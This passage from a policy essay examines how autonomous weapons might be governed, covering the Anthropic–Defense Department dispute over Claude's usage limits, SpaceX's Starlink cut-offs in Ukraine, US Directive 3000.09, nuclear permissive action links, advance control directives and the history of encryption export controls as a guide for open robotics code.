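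Companies also exclude whole regions. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their services only in listed countries, which do not include China or Russia. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its exclusion to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from places such as China. A supplier can check a buyer's location and ownership more easily than its purpose, but such rules are crude because they exclude a Chinese hospital but not a careless arms maker in an approved country, which only the usage policy restricts. Excluded buyers can also use an intermediary, as Beihang University did to get American flight-test software.

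### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The biggest test so far of a developer's restrictions on weapons use began in autumn 2025. The US Defense Department wanted to add Anthropic's model Claude to a new platform and told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

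Anthropic's argument was partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the military's operational expertise. The company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose and values.

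The Department argued that the armed forces should decide which lawful operations to carry out, without a supplier's permission. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also accused the company of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits.

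Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes media reports that the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to that use.

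On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to label it a supply chain risk or to declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Department then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged both designations in court.

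Anthropic won the first ruling on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The law in that case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The evidence also undercut the fear of a hidden off switch, because Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the Department has it on its systems, and the Department tests each new model before using it. Lin added that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

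A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other law. Bot Mutiny explains that this law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that the law requires no bad motive, saying the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also took seriously the risk that overly constrained models would shut down and cause important operations to fail.

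Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that the law was aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the government's demands or risk the same label.

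On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed several pro-executive rulings since 2018. Meanwhile, the Department has been replacing Claude. It planned to finish by September 30, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

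The two courts considered different parts of Anthropic's control over its customer. Lin focused on models the Department already had, which the company cannot access or change. The appeals court considered the next version, which Anthropic would train and the Department would need because it could not use systems "trapped in amber". Control over updates complicates the case for supplier restrictions because it helps a company enforce its terms but may also lead an army to see the company as a danger.

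The clause also did not stop the Department from getting advanced AI. JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* notes that OpenAI made a deal to supply the Department after the dispute began. A developer that withholds its product cannot stop an army from using a competitor's. The dispute could still discourage other developers from setting similar restrictions, since Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

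### Cutting off Starlink terminals in Ukraine

A supplier, SpaceX, had more success in Ukraine in February 2026. Ukrainian forces have relied on its satellite internet service, Starlink, since the Russian invasion in 2022. *Russian drones use Starlink* reports that Russian forces had obtained terminals on the black market and put them on reconnaissance and attack drones. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, found that the satellite link extended the range of drones that pilots steer by video and let Russia threaten supply lines further behind the front.

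SpaceX and the Ukrainian government responded in two steps, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site. First, SpaceX disconnected terminals moving faster than about 75 to 90 kilometres an hour, which hampered fast drones. Then they required every terminal in Ukraine to be on a government-approved list. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence writes in *Countering russian drones* that the cabinet introduced the list and that the ministry would run it with SpaceX. OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw, reports that unregistered terminals were cut off on February 5.

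The cut-off quickly affected Russian forces. OSW found that it contributed to worse Russian communications. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) cites a source in Ukraine's General Staff who said that the cut-off had led to fewer attacks in some areas. Ukraine had an interest in reporting a success, but the Russian side complained too. The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* quotes a Russian military channel that blamed SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, for "the massive failure of terminals".

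The effect on drone attacks is less clear. *Starlink Shutdown Blunts Russia's Newest Battlefield Advantage* (2026) cites an estimate that attacks fell by up to 15% in one area, but the weather changed and Russian forces regrouped at about the same time. Russia also had substitutes, though poor ones. Its own satellite terminals need larger dishes, which Ukrainian forces can spot and destroy more easily. Drones can relay radio signals over longer distances, but this takes extra aircraft and crews.

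Registration also created work for Ukraine, which had about 30,000 systems in use, according to Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026). Many units had bought their own terminals outside official channels, and some soldiers expected the process to be messy. Ukrainian troops could lose service if their terminals were missing from the list. Because the list identifies terminals rather than the people using them, an enemy who captured a registered terminal could still use it.

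SpaceX could do this because every terminal depends on satellites that the company controls, and an unauthorised user cannot copy a satellite network as they could a program. But the cut-off restricted communications rather than objectives. It could stop a pilot from steering a drone or changing its target in flight. The example drone, which finds its target with an onboard model, would still attack after losing its link, and its crew could no longer call it off. Cutting links may therefore give an enemy another reason to make its weapons more autonomous.

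### The objection that nobody elected the suppliers

Many people think private companies should not decide how an army fights. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to dictate how the military wages war, and Hegseth complained of "unelected tech executives". The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, made the same argument in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, saying that operational control belonged to the president and the Department, "not a tech company". This is a problem whatever one thinks of Anthropic, because voters can't remove a company's board as they can a government, and the company's terms may reflect commercial interests or the opinions of a few executives.

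A company can refuse to supply a product for some purpose without claiming to command anyone. Anthropic accepted that the Department makes military decisions, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A maker who believes that a product will fail in a certain use also has good reason to say so. Allowing "all lawful uses" does not deal with this problem, because a use can be lawful and still be beyond what the product does reliably. The buyer can run its own tests, as the Department does, but it may not know where to look for failures that the maker has already seen.

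This answer is weaker when the customer has no alternative or when the company wants to judge individual operations. SpaceX had earlier taken steps to stop Ukraine's own forces from using Starlink with drones, according to *Russian drones use Starlink*, and it limited where the service worked. An army that depends on one network cannot easily change supplier during a war. The real-time calls that Michael described would raise a similar concern, since a company employee could delay a particular strike.

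Unpredictable terms are also a problem, because an army cannot plan around a product if the supplier may forbid more uses later. In Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". A company could address much of this concern by publishing its limits before the sale, explaining them in terms of what the product can do, and giving long notice before withdrawing support. It could also leave decisions about individual operations to the customer.

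Public authorities can take over some of these decisions. In the 2026 Starlink case, Ukraine's government decided who was authorised and SpaceX enforced the decision, which is easier to defend than a company choosing sides on its own. The robot makers also asked for regulation. But neither a company's terms nor a list of approved terminals determines which officer may set a weapon's objective. Anthropic's clause would have kept Claude out of autonomous warfare altogether, and terms allowing "all lawful uses" leave the choice of officer to the military's own chain of command.

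## The case for military command authority and technical locks

Armies already have rules about who may order an attack. A platoon leader can usually return fire without asking anyone, but needs permission from higher up for an air strike, and a government may require a minister's approval to attack some targets, such as a dam. Supporters of a military approach want to build these rules into the machine, so that a drone accepts an objective only from someone who would be allowed to order the same attack by other means.

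Unlike export law, command authority covers a state's own forces, and it applies at the planning stage, when the machine's purpose is known. A supplier doesn't know where the friendly troops are and cannot court-martial anyone, though it may know more than a commander does about how the detector fails.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States has published its rules in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

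US policy does not require a person to approve each strike, although War on the Rocks, a defence website, points out that officials and think tanks often cite a requirement for a human in the loop. According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgement means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the circumstances. So the crew of the example drone may have exercised enough judgement by choosing the vehicle type, the square and the two hours, even though nobody chose the specific vehicle it hits.

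The directive, like the description from the UN talks, classifies this drone as autonomous because its crew chose a type of vehicle rather than a particular formation. A weapon meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous.

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it reaches the troops. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. They check, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that it completes attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it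 must stop the attack or request input from its operator, so the drone would have to stop hunting for targets at the edge of the square and at 16:00.

There are four exemptions:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vessels and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels against equipment
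- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

A ship's Phalanx gun would normally fall under the second. The drone fits none of them, because it searches for vehicles to destroy. The directive does not cover mines.

Senior review therefore governs the kinds of objective a weapon may have, while commanders choose particular objectives within those kinds. If programmers taught the drone to attack lorries as well, its targets could differ enough from the approved set to require another review, but a colonel could move the square two kilometres without one. The directive also provides a useful check on repurposing within the armed forces, because the commanders who run US operations around the world need approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions.

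It is hard to tell how strict the review is in practice. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) considers a significant loophole. Human Rights Watch also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that some experts liked the revision because its flow chart and new advisory group made a vague process clear enough to follow, though it added no major limits. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver and to report every year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

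### Keeping out unauthorised parties

The directive also covers people with no authority, such as hackers or enemy soldiers. Designers must include anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity proportionate to the harm that could follow from a mistaken attack or from "unauthorized parties" interfering with the weapon. The armed services must then watch for later changes that weaken the weapon's resistance to interference. The directive does not prescribe any particular lock.

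The 2012 version used a stronger phrase, "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic criticises the Pentagon for deleting several references to loss of control, and notes that US diplomats have repeatedly objected to the word "control" in international meetings. The change probably matters little for technical locks, because anyone who takes over a weapon also interferes with it, and the new wording more clearly covers an enemy who only jams or misleads it. It matters more for the wider dispute over how much control humans should keep.

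The 2023 text also added a call for technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can understand and audit, which may help with access controls. Scharre (2023) connects this change to the rise since 2012 of deep learning systems, which are often hard to explain. An audit trail could show who enlarged the drone's square and when, which would deter some abuses that a lock permits.

### The 2026 argument over definitions

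On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Its goals also include speeding up deployment and adapting commercial and open-source AI.

A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned in a letter to Hegseth that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego was particularly worried that an adversary might provoke such an incident to get the country where it happened to restrict or close US bases. A lock on activation would not prevent this, because an adversary that can trick an authorised weapon into mistaking an ally's lorry for a target does not need the activation code.

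Much of the argument was about what counts as an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should include the software that commands drones as well as the drones themselves. Such software can combine reports from many sensors, assign targets and decide which drone should strike. If a program finds an armoured vehicle and sends the nearest drone to attack it, the program has chosen the target, so reviewing the drone alone would miss that decision. The paper predicts that software will soon make such choices without a human operator. A lock on each drone would then matter less than control over who can log in to the program and change its priorities.

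Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers a smaller update. Tan argues that some weapons that can act autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy classifies them that way. The directive's wording allows this because the category depends on what a weapon is meant to do. For some homing missiles, it even depends on crews following procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in view. The example drone could also change category if only its instructions changed. If the Pentagon wants to rely on that difference, a technical lock on the autonomous mode would be more convincing than a rule in a manual.

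The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. One analyst called this a "big change". It would bring the rules closer to the stage when staff enter the square and the times.

The draft that the Senate committee finished on June 10 would write the existing review into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that weapons would need a way for operators to intervene, a manual fallback, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The draft also urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it treats command authority as a condition for having these weapons rather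 than a reason to avoid them. But the Pentagon office that would test whether the weapons work as expected faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

### Codes for nuclear weapons

The best-known lock that enforces command authority is the permissive action link, which stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. In newer designs, entering a few wrong codes locks the weapon, and tampering can disable it without a nuclear explosion. A thief would then have a dangerous object that does not work as a bomb. US launch procedures also require two people to agree that an order is genuine.

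The United States introduced these locks because it did not fully trust the people who held its weapons. In the 1950s, a general who commanded nuclear weapons could in practice have used them without permission. Many weapons were in allied countries, where the local army or an invader might have seized them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all US nuclear weapons in Europe, at a cost of $23 million. The locks made it safer to spread the weapons among more bases, and dispersed weapons were harder for the Soviet Union to destroy or capture. Locks could similarly make governments more willing to give autonomous weapons to junior crews or allies, which may or may not be good.

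Military leaders resisted the locks for years because they feared losing their independence and worried that a lock might fail in a crisis. The nuclear safety expert Bruce Blair said that the US Air Force set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, and that launch checklists still included this code until 1977. The Air Force disputed his account. If Blair was right, the locks gave little real protection, because the people who ran the missiles cared more about being able to launch. A drone unit could similarly undermine its lock by writing the code on the lid of the box.

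### A lock on a cheap drone

Drones lack some of the features that make nuclear locks work. A state has a limited number of nuclear weapons and guards them closely. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of around 400 types, according to CSIS. To lock them, its military would have to deliver codes to thousands of crews, often under jamming, and replace the codes whenever the enemy captured a set. A nuclear weapon that fails to arm in peacetime does no harm, but soldiers relying on a drone may die if it rejects a valid code during an assault.

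A drone is also much easier to rebuild than a nuclear weapon. The designers of a nuclear lock can bury parts of it deep inside a device that few people know how to make. An enemy who captures a locked drone can throw away its electronics and keep the airframe, motors and explosive. The lock may still protect the trained detector and the mission data, which are probably harder to replace. A large missile with specialised electronics is more comparable to a nuclear weapon.

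Even a perfect lock on activation would not stop an authorised crew from entering the wrong square, or a vehicle type that the detector confuses with a bus. Locking the objective too would therefore be more useful. The drone could reject any mission file without a digital signature from the right headquarters, so a junior crew could launch it but not enlarge the square. Some nuclear locks similarly encrypt settings that the weapon needs to detonate properly. But a signature shows only that the right person approved the file, not that they read it carefully or that the objective is lawful.

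### Advance control directives

A proposal in Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) deals more directly with the content of the objective. Before deployment, a commander would write an "advance control directive" that authorises certain actions and sets limits on them for a period when nobody can intervene. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, takes the idea from medicine, where patients can record which treatments they want if they later become unable to decide.

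The proposal addresses a problem of speed. A defensive system may act faster than a person can follow, while an underwater vehicle may do so little for weeks that its supervisors stop paying attention. In both cases, a person supervising in real time may have little influence. Devitt would have commanders think through their decisions beforehand. They could practise in simulations that slow down the fast systems and speed up the slow ones, and use what they learn to decide what to authorise.

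Devitt does not prescribe a form. For the example drone, a commander might write something like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Mission | Destroy one armoured vehicle of the named type, to slow the enemy's advance on the bridge |
| Area and time | The marked square, 14:00 to 16:00 today |
| Forbidden targets | The ambulance version, all other vehicles, and anything within 300 metres of the clinic |
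| Conditions for launch | No snow, because nobody has tested the detector in it; no report of civilian traffic in the last 20 minutes |
| If the radio link fails | Continue within these limits and accept no new instructions |
| If the drone finds no target | Leave the square by 16:00 and land at the recovery point with the charge disarmed |
| Changes | The crew may shrink the area, shorten the time or cancel; only the battalion commander may add anything |
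| Information used | Aerial photographs from 13:20, the detector's test results, the legal adviser's comments |
| Responsibility | The commander for the objective and limits; the crew for entering them correctly and checking the launch conditions; the test officer for the accuracy of the results |

To fill in the form, somebody has to find out whether the detector can recognise the ambulance version and where the clinic is, which a lock would not require. The entry on changes treats cuts and additions differently so that a crew with new information can make the attack safer without waiting for permission. After a bad strike, investigators would have a record of what the commander knew and allowed, but courts would still have to decide liability.

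A signature means little if the commander had no real choice. Devitt says that moral responsibility requires the freedom to decide, knowledge of the circumstances and the ability to act on one's intentions. A commander who saw only the favourable test results would lack the knowledge, and one under pressure to approve 200 such forms in one morning would have little freedom. A patient's directive carries more weight if the patient had long and well-informed conversations with doctors. Similarly, a commander would need time with testers, lawyers and the machine itself.

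The medical comparison also weakens the proposal. Devitt acknowledges a lot of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness takes turns that nobody planned for. War does too, and Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. In the drone's case, refugees might stop beside the armoured vehicle at 15:10, after the radio link has failed. Devitt replies that machines can have much narrower tasks than a dying patient's doctors, so commanders may be able to plan for some of those tasks well enough. This seems right for a short mission over empty ground but doubtful for a long one in a town.

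*Taming Killer Robots* (Cook, 2019), by a US Air Force lawyer, proposes judging human control by time, geography and "discernment", which can help in deciding whether limits are narrow enough. The first two are easy to read off a written directive. The Harpy, for example, can search for radars for up to two and a half hours with no operator in control, so a commander who releases one has to rely on older information towards the end of the flight. Our drone's two hours are not much better. A cautious commander might cut them to 20 minutes and send a second drone later.

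### When the seller keeps a key

An army that buys weapons may not be the only one with authority over them. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory, but the weapons depended on locks and command systems that Russia controlled. Pakistan later worried that US technology for locking Pakistani nuclear weapons might come with a hidden kill switch. In any case, the United States decided it could not legally supply the technology.

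Conventional weapons have reportedly been locked too. In December 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing US officials, that the United States had secretly modified the HIMARS rocket launchers it gave Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range missiles. Washington wanted to avoid strikes deep inside Russia. Ukraine first fired US long-range ATACMS missiles in October 2023, after Washington had agreed to supply them. If the report is accurate, the United States chose who could use the launchers and also limited where Ukrainian commanders could set objectives for them.

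The United States has a different kind of influence over F-35 fighters sold abroad, because most foreign buyers depend on American facilities to update the aircraft's mission data. These files include the signatures of enemy radars, which the aircraft compares with what its sensors detect. In March 2025 some Europeans feared that the United States could switch the aircraft off remotely, and the Pentagon office that runs the programme denied that any kill switch existed. Even if there is no kill switch, an F-35 without new data would gradually get worse at recognising new threats, though it would still fly. This dependence would matter even more for an autonomous weapon, since whoever updates its library of signatures also shapes its target profile.

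Sellers can defend such control as an extension of export licensing, because it can keep working after delivery. But it also lets them influence another country's war, and a buyer may discover the restriction only when it needs the weapon. The US government does not want vendors to have this control over its own systems. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the June memorandum calls for contracts that prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. CSIS similarly argues that the military should own the software that coordinates its drones, because a capability this important, like the nuclear arsenal, should not be in a private company's hands. US allies could make the same argument about American software.

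### Authorised people with unlawful aims

Command authority offers little protection against a commander who sets an unlawful objective. A signed mission file would open every lock described above, even if the mission were to attack a village market. Directive 3000.09 requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to follow the law of war, and its legal reviews can keep an unlawful type of weapon out of service, but neither the requirement nor the reviews can stop a particular order when it is given.

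In a traditional army, an order to attack needs staff officers to plan it and crews to load and fire. Any of them may refuse, delay or tell someone. Autonomous weapons reduce the number of people who can do this. CSIS estimates that a strike with a single pilot-steered drone currently takes three to six people, and it presents software as the only way to reduce that burden. Needing fewer people is a military advantage, but it also removes an unplanned safeguard. If the weapons have a lock that only a few officers can open, those officers might be able to send thousands of machines against a target, or against their own government's opponents, without anyone else being able to stop them.

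Institutions are moving toward more central control. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a US command dedicated to autonomous warfare, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. A single command could apply one standard for testing and training, and Congress could question it more easily than scattered programmes. But it could also put a great deal of force under the control of fewer people.

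Supporters of locks can reply that having no locks is worse, because anyone who gets hold of an unlocked weapon can command it. They can also design locks that divide power. Nuclear procedures already require two people, and an army could require a second signature for missions that are long, cover a wide area or have targets near civilians. The second person should not report to the first, or the signature will soon become a formality. A military lawyer outside the unit might fill this role. It would also help if any crew member could cancel an attack alone, without a code.

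Requiring two signatures would slow some legitimate attacks, and commanders under fire would ask for exceptions. It would not stop an unlawful attack that a government's whole chain of command wants, because both signatories would approve it.

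## The case for keeping code open and regulating conduct

Export licences, supplier terms and command locks are meant to stop the wrong person before an attack happens. Defenders of open code think general-purpose software should not be controlled this way. They would let anyone have a flight-control program or a vision library, and have the law punish people who arm a machine or attack somebody with it.

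Suppose 50,000 people download a free flight-control program in a year, and five of them want to build a weapon. An identity check would delay all 50,000 and reduce their privacy, and the project would lose contributors who can't pass it or won't try. The check might stop one of the five. The other four would get the one copy they need by lying, asking a friend or finding an older version. A rule against arming drones, like the US federal law of 2018, would barely affect ordinary users, because they don't intend to arm anything.

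People can support keeping code open and still want to ban autonomous weapons. Bland and Stilgoe signed the 2015 open letter calling for such a ban, yet they warned in the Guardian that year about restricting software. A treaty can prohibit armies from deploying a weapon and still let people write navigation code without a licence.

### When encryption was a munition

The United States has tried to restrict general-purpose software before. For decades it treated encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, as a munition. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) explain that this made some sense after the Second World War, when almost all the customers were military, but less once banks and computer companies needed encryption too. Both were critical of the controls, and both worked for a computer company,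 Sun Microsystems, when they wrote it.

A munitions licence named the product and the customer, and could take weeks or months to get. Companies that sold through resellers often didn't know who the final customer was. Officials could refuse a sale even if the buyer could easily get something similar elsewhere. Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, set terms for moving commercial encryption to the more lenient Commerce Department list, but still declared that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed. The order also justified controlling encryption software by its "functional capacity", regardless of any information it might convey.

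No law restricted the use of encryption inside the United States, but export rules weakened it there too. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a strong version for Americans and a weak one for foreigners was expensive, especially as the two had to work together, so companies had good reason to sell everyone the weak one. Under a 1992 deal, products with keys of up to 40 bits got quick export approval, but a personal computer could break such a key in about a month. The weaker security that Americans got as a result is good evidence that restrictions on general software burden civilians.

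Free software also made the rules hard to enforce. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy, an email encryption program whose keys were far longer than the rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for over a year and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government did not challenge it. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes another case, in which officials allowed the export of a book of encryption code but not a diskette of the same code. A federal trial court sided with the officials and declined to second-guess them on foreign policy.

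### Is source code speech?

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program that fit on fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the code, a paper about it, or even instructions in English. Bernstein sued, arguing that the licence requirement violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges held that the First Amendment protects cryptographers' source code. They reasoned that programmers write source code partly for other people to read, that a computer can run it only after another program translates it into object code, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that code also makes a machine do something, but the majority held that this didn't remove its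 protection. They found the export licensing system unconstitutional because officials could refuse anything they considered contrary to national security or foreign policy, an application could wait indefinitely once it reached the President, and no court could review a refusal.

Judge T.G. Nelson dissented. Most people who obtain encryption code want it to protect their messages and will never read the code, so Nelson thought exporting it was more like handing over a tool than making a speech.

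This case gives defenders of open code only limited support. The majority said that much software is not expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court later withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges. The government then relaxed the rules, and in February 2000 it reportedly told Bernstein that he could post his code online.

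The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a better guide. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It also said that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce the harm "in a direct and material way". The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met that standard.

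Applied to robotics, this test would require the government to show that licensing a public flight-control program makes attacks materially harder. Defenders of openness dispute that it does. The government would have an easier case for licensing a trained vehicle detector, because its parameters are millions of numbers that nobody reads for ideas, so they resemble object code more than source code. In either case, the First Amendment binds only American authorities.

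### How the controls ended, and what remained

The government gave way on encryption exports in stages. In 1996 it allowed exports with 56-bit keys if the manufacturer promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000 it allowed exports of any key length to most non-government buyers after a technical review, except in seven countries it accused of supporting terrorism.

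Diffie and Landau give several reasons for this retreat. Internet commerce needed strong encryption, and European governments were loosening their own rules. Open-source programs came from loose groups of volunteers around the world, so there was often no manufacturer to hold responsible. If a program left the United States without encryption, foreign programmers could add it. The armed forces also wanted to buy commercial products with good security, which companies had little reason to make if they couldn't export them.

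Congress also considered a rule much like the one defenders of open robotics want. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act, which never passed, would have let Americans abroad use any encryption they liked, except in committing a felony.

The 2000 rules did not end licensing, however. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) explains that the government kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and military organisations. Diffie and Landau disliked the controls but conclude that the policy succeeded in limiting encryption for forty of its fifty years. The precedent therefore supports lifting controls on published and mass-market software, but not on sales to military customers.

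### From encryption to weapons software

Like encryption, robotics code is hard to classify because it has both civilian and military uses. A cipher that can protect a bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message, and the code that keeps a camera drone level in the wind will do the same for an attack drone. Robotics code also has authors all over the world.

The public-domain exemption now covers most published robotics code, which helps the defenders of openness because they are mainly defending an existing rule against new restrictions. In the 1990s, by contrast, encryption fell outside the usual exceptions for publicly available software.

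But encryption protects the people who use it, and everyone benefits when shops and hospitals use it. A 1996 National Research Council panel, most of whose members had security clearances, concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. A similar panel seems very unlikely to conclude this about software that recognises armoured vehicles and steers a weapon into them. Restricting such software would burden few civilian users. Its makers sell to armies, so they also have less reason than the internet companies did to campaign for the freedom to publish.

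An encryption program is also useful as soon as it runs on an ordinary computer, whereas the example drone needs an airframe, an explosive charge and a lot of testing as well as code. This difference supports both sides of the argument. Flight software does little damage by itself, so there is less reason to restrict it, but a government that wants to hinder weapon builders can restrict explosives, which can't be downloaded. Overall, the comparison with encryption is strong for the general parts of an autonomous weapon but weak for the parts adapted for attack.

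### What robotics gains from openness

Suppose a laboratory reports that its four-legged robot can cross rubble. If the team publishes its code and designs, another laboratory can build the same robot, run the same program and see how often it falls. If the team publishes only a paper, researchers at the second laboratory have to recreate the program from a description, and when their robot falls, they can't tell whether the method or their copy of it is at fault.

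Righetti and Boulanin credit openness with making research reproducible, speeding up development and creating an international community of researchers. Openness also makes it much cheaper to start. A student can learn on free software and print many of the parts, and a small company can spend its money on a crop-monitoring robot instead of rewriting basic navigation code. Righetti and Boulanin have no doubt that these resources should remain open, though they recognise that the Islamic State used commercial drones and open-source control software for attacks.

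Openness also lets people share repairs, though the record on security is mixed. Righetti and Boulanin mention that unknown actors tried to insert a backdoor into XZ Utils, a compression program distributed with Linux. The attackers exploited the project's willingness to accept help from strangers. But an engineer from outside the project, investigating slow logins in 2024, was able to inspect the software and found the backdoor. Open code can still go unchecked, and most users of ROS, the open robotics software, admit that they don't invest enough in cybersecurity.

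The risks of openness may grow as robotics models become more general. Righetti and Boulanin warn that models that work with many kinds of robots and sensors are increasingly "misuse-ready", because adapting them takes less engineering. The claim that restrictions barely hinder an attacker is most convincing when publication would save little work, and less so for a new model that would replace a year of work by a skilled team, at least until somebody else publishes a similar one.

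### Smaller states under attack

Large military powers can pay for their own closed software. A smaller country facing an invasion may have neither the money nor the time, and it may not want to depend on a foreign licensing office. Ukrainian manufacturers could build attack drones on Betaflight without anyone's permission, and 3D printing and open designs made production cheaper. Restricting software like Betaflight might have hurt Ukraine more than Russia, which had a larger arms industry before the war.

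A country defending itself can use a public program without its allies' approval. Supporters of licensing could reply that governments can approve exports to such a country, but its access would then depend on its allies' politics, as Ukraine reportedly found when it received rocket launchers that could not fire long-range missiles.

Invaders can use the same program, and so can armed groups that nobody would want to help. Openness tends to help whoever has the fewest alternatives, which may be a small democracy or a militia. Self-defence is therefore a good reason not to restrict general software, but it does not show that openness makes the world safer overall. The argument also depends on the law being able to deal with people who misuse what they download.

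### Who answers for the attack

Lawyers have long disagreed about whom to blame when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, by Marchant, Allenby and colleagues, describes an early version of the problem from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who found serious difficulties with blaming the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine itself.

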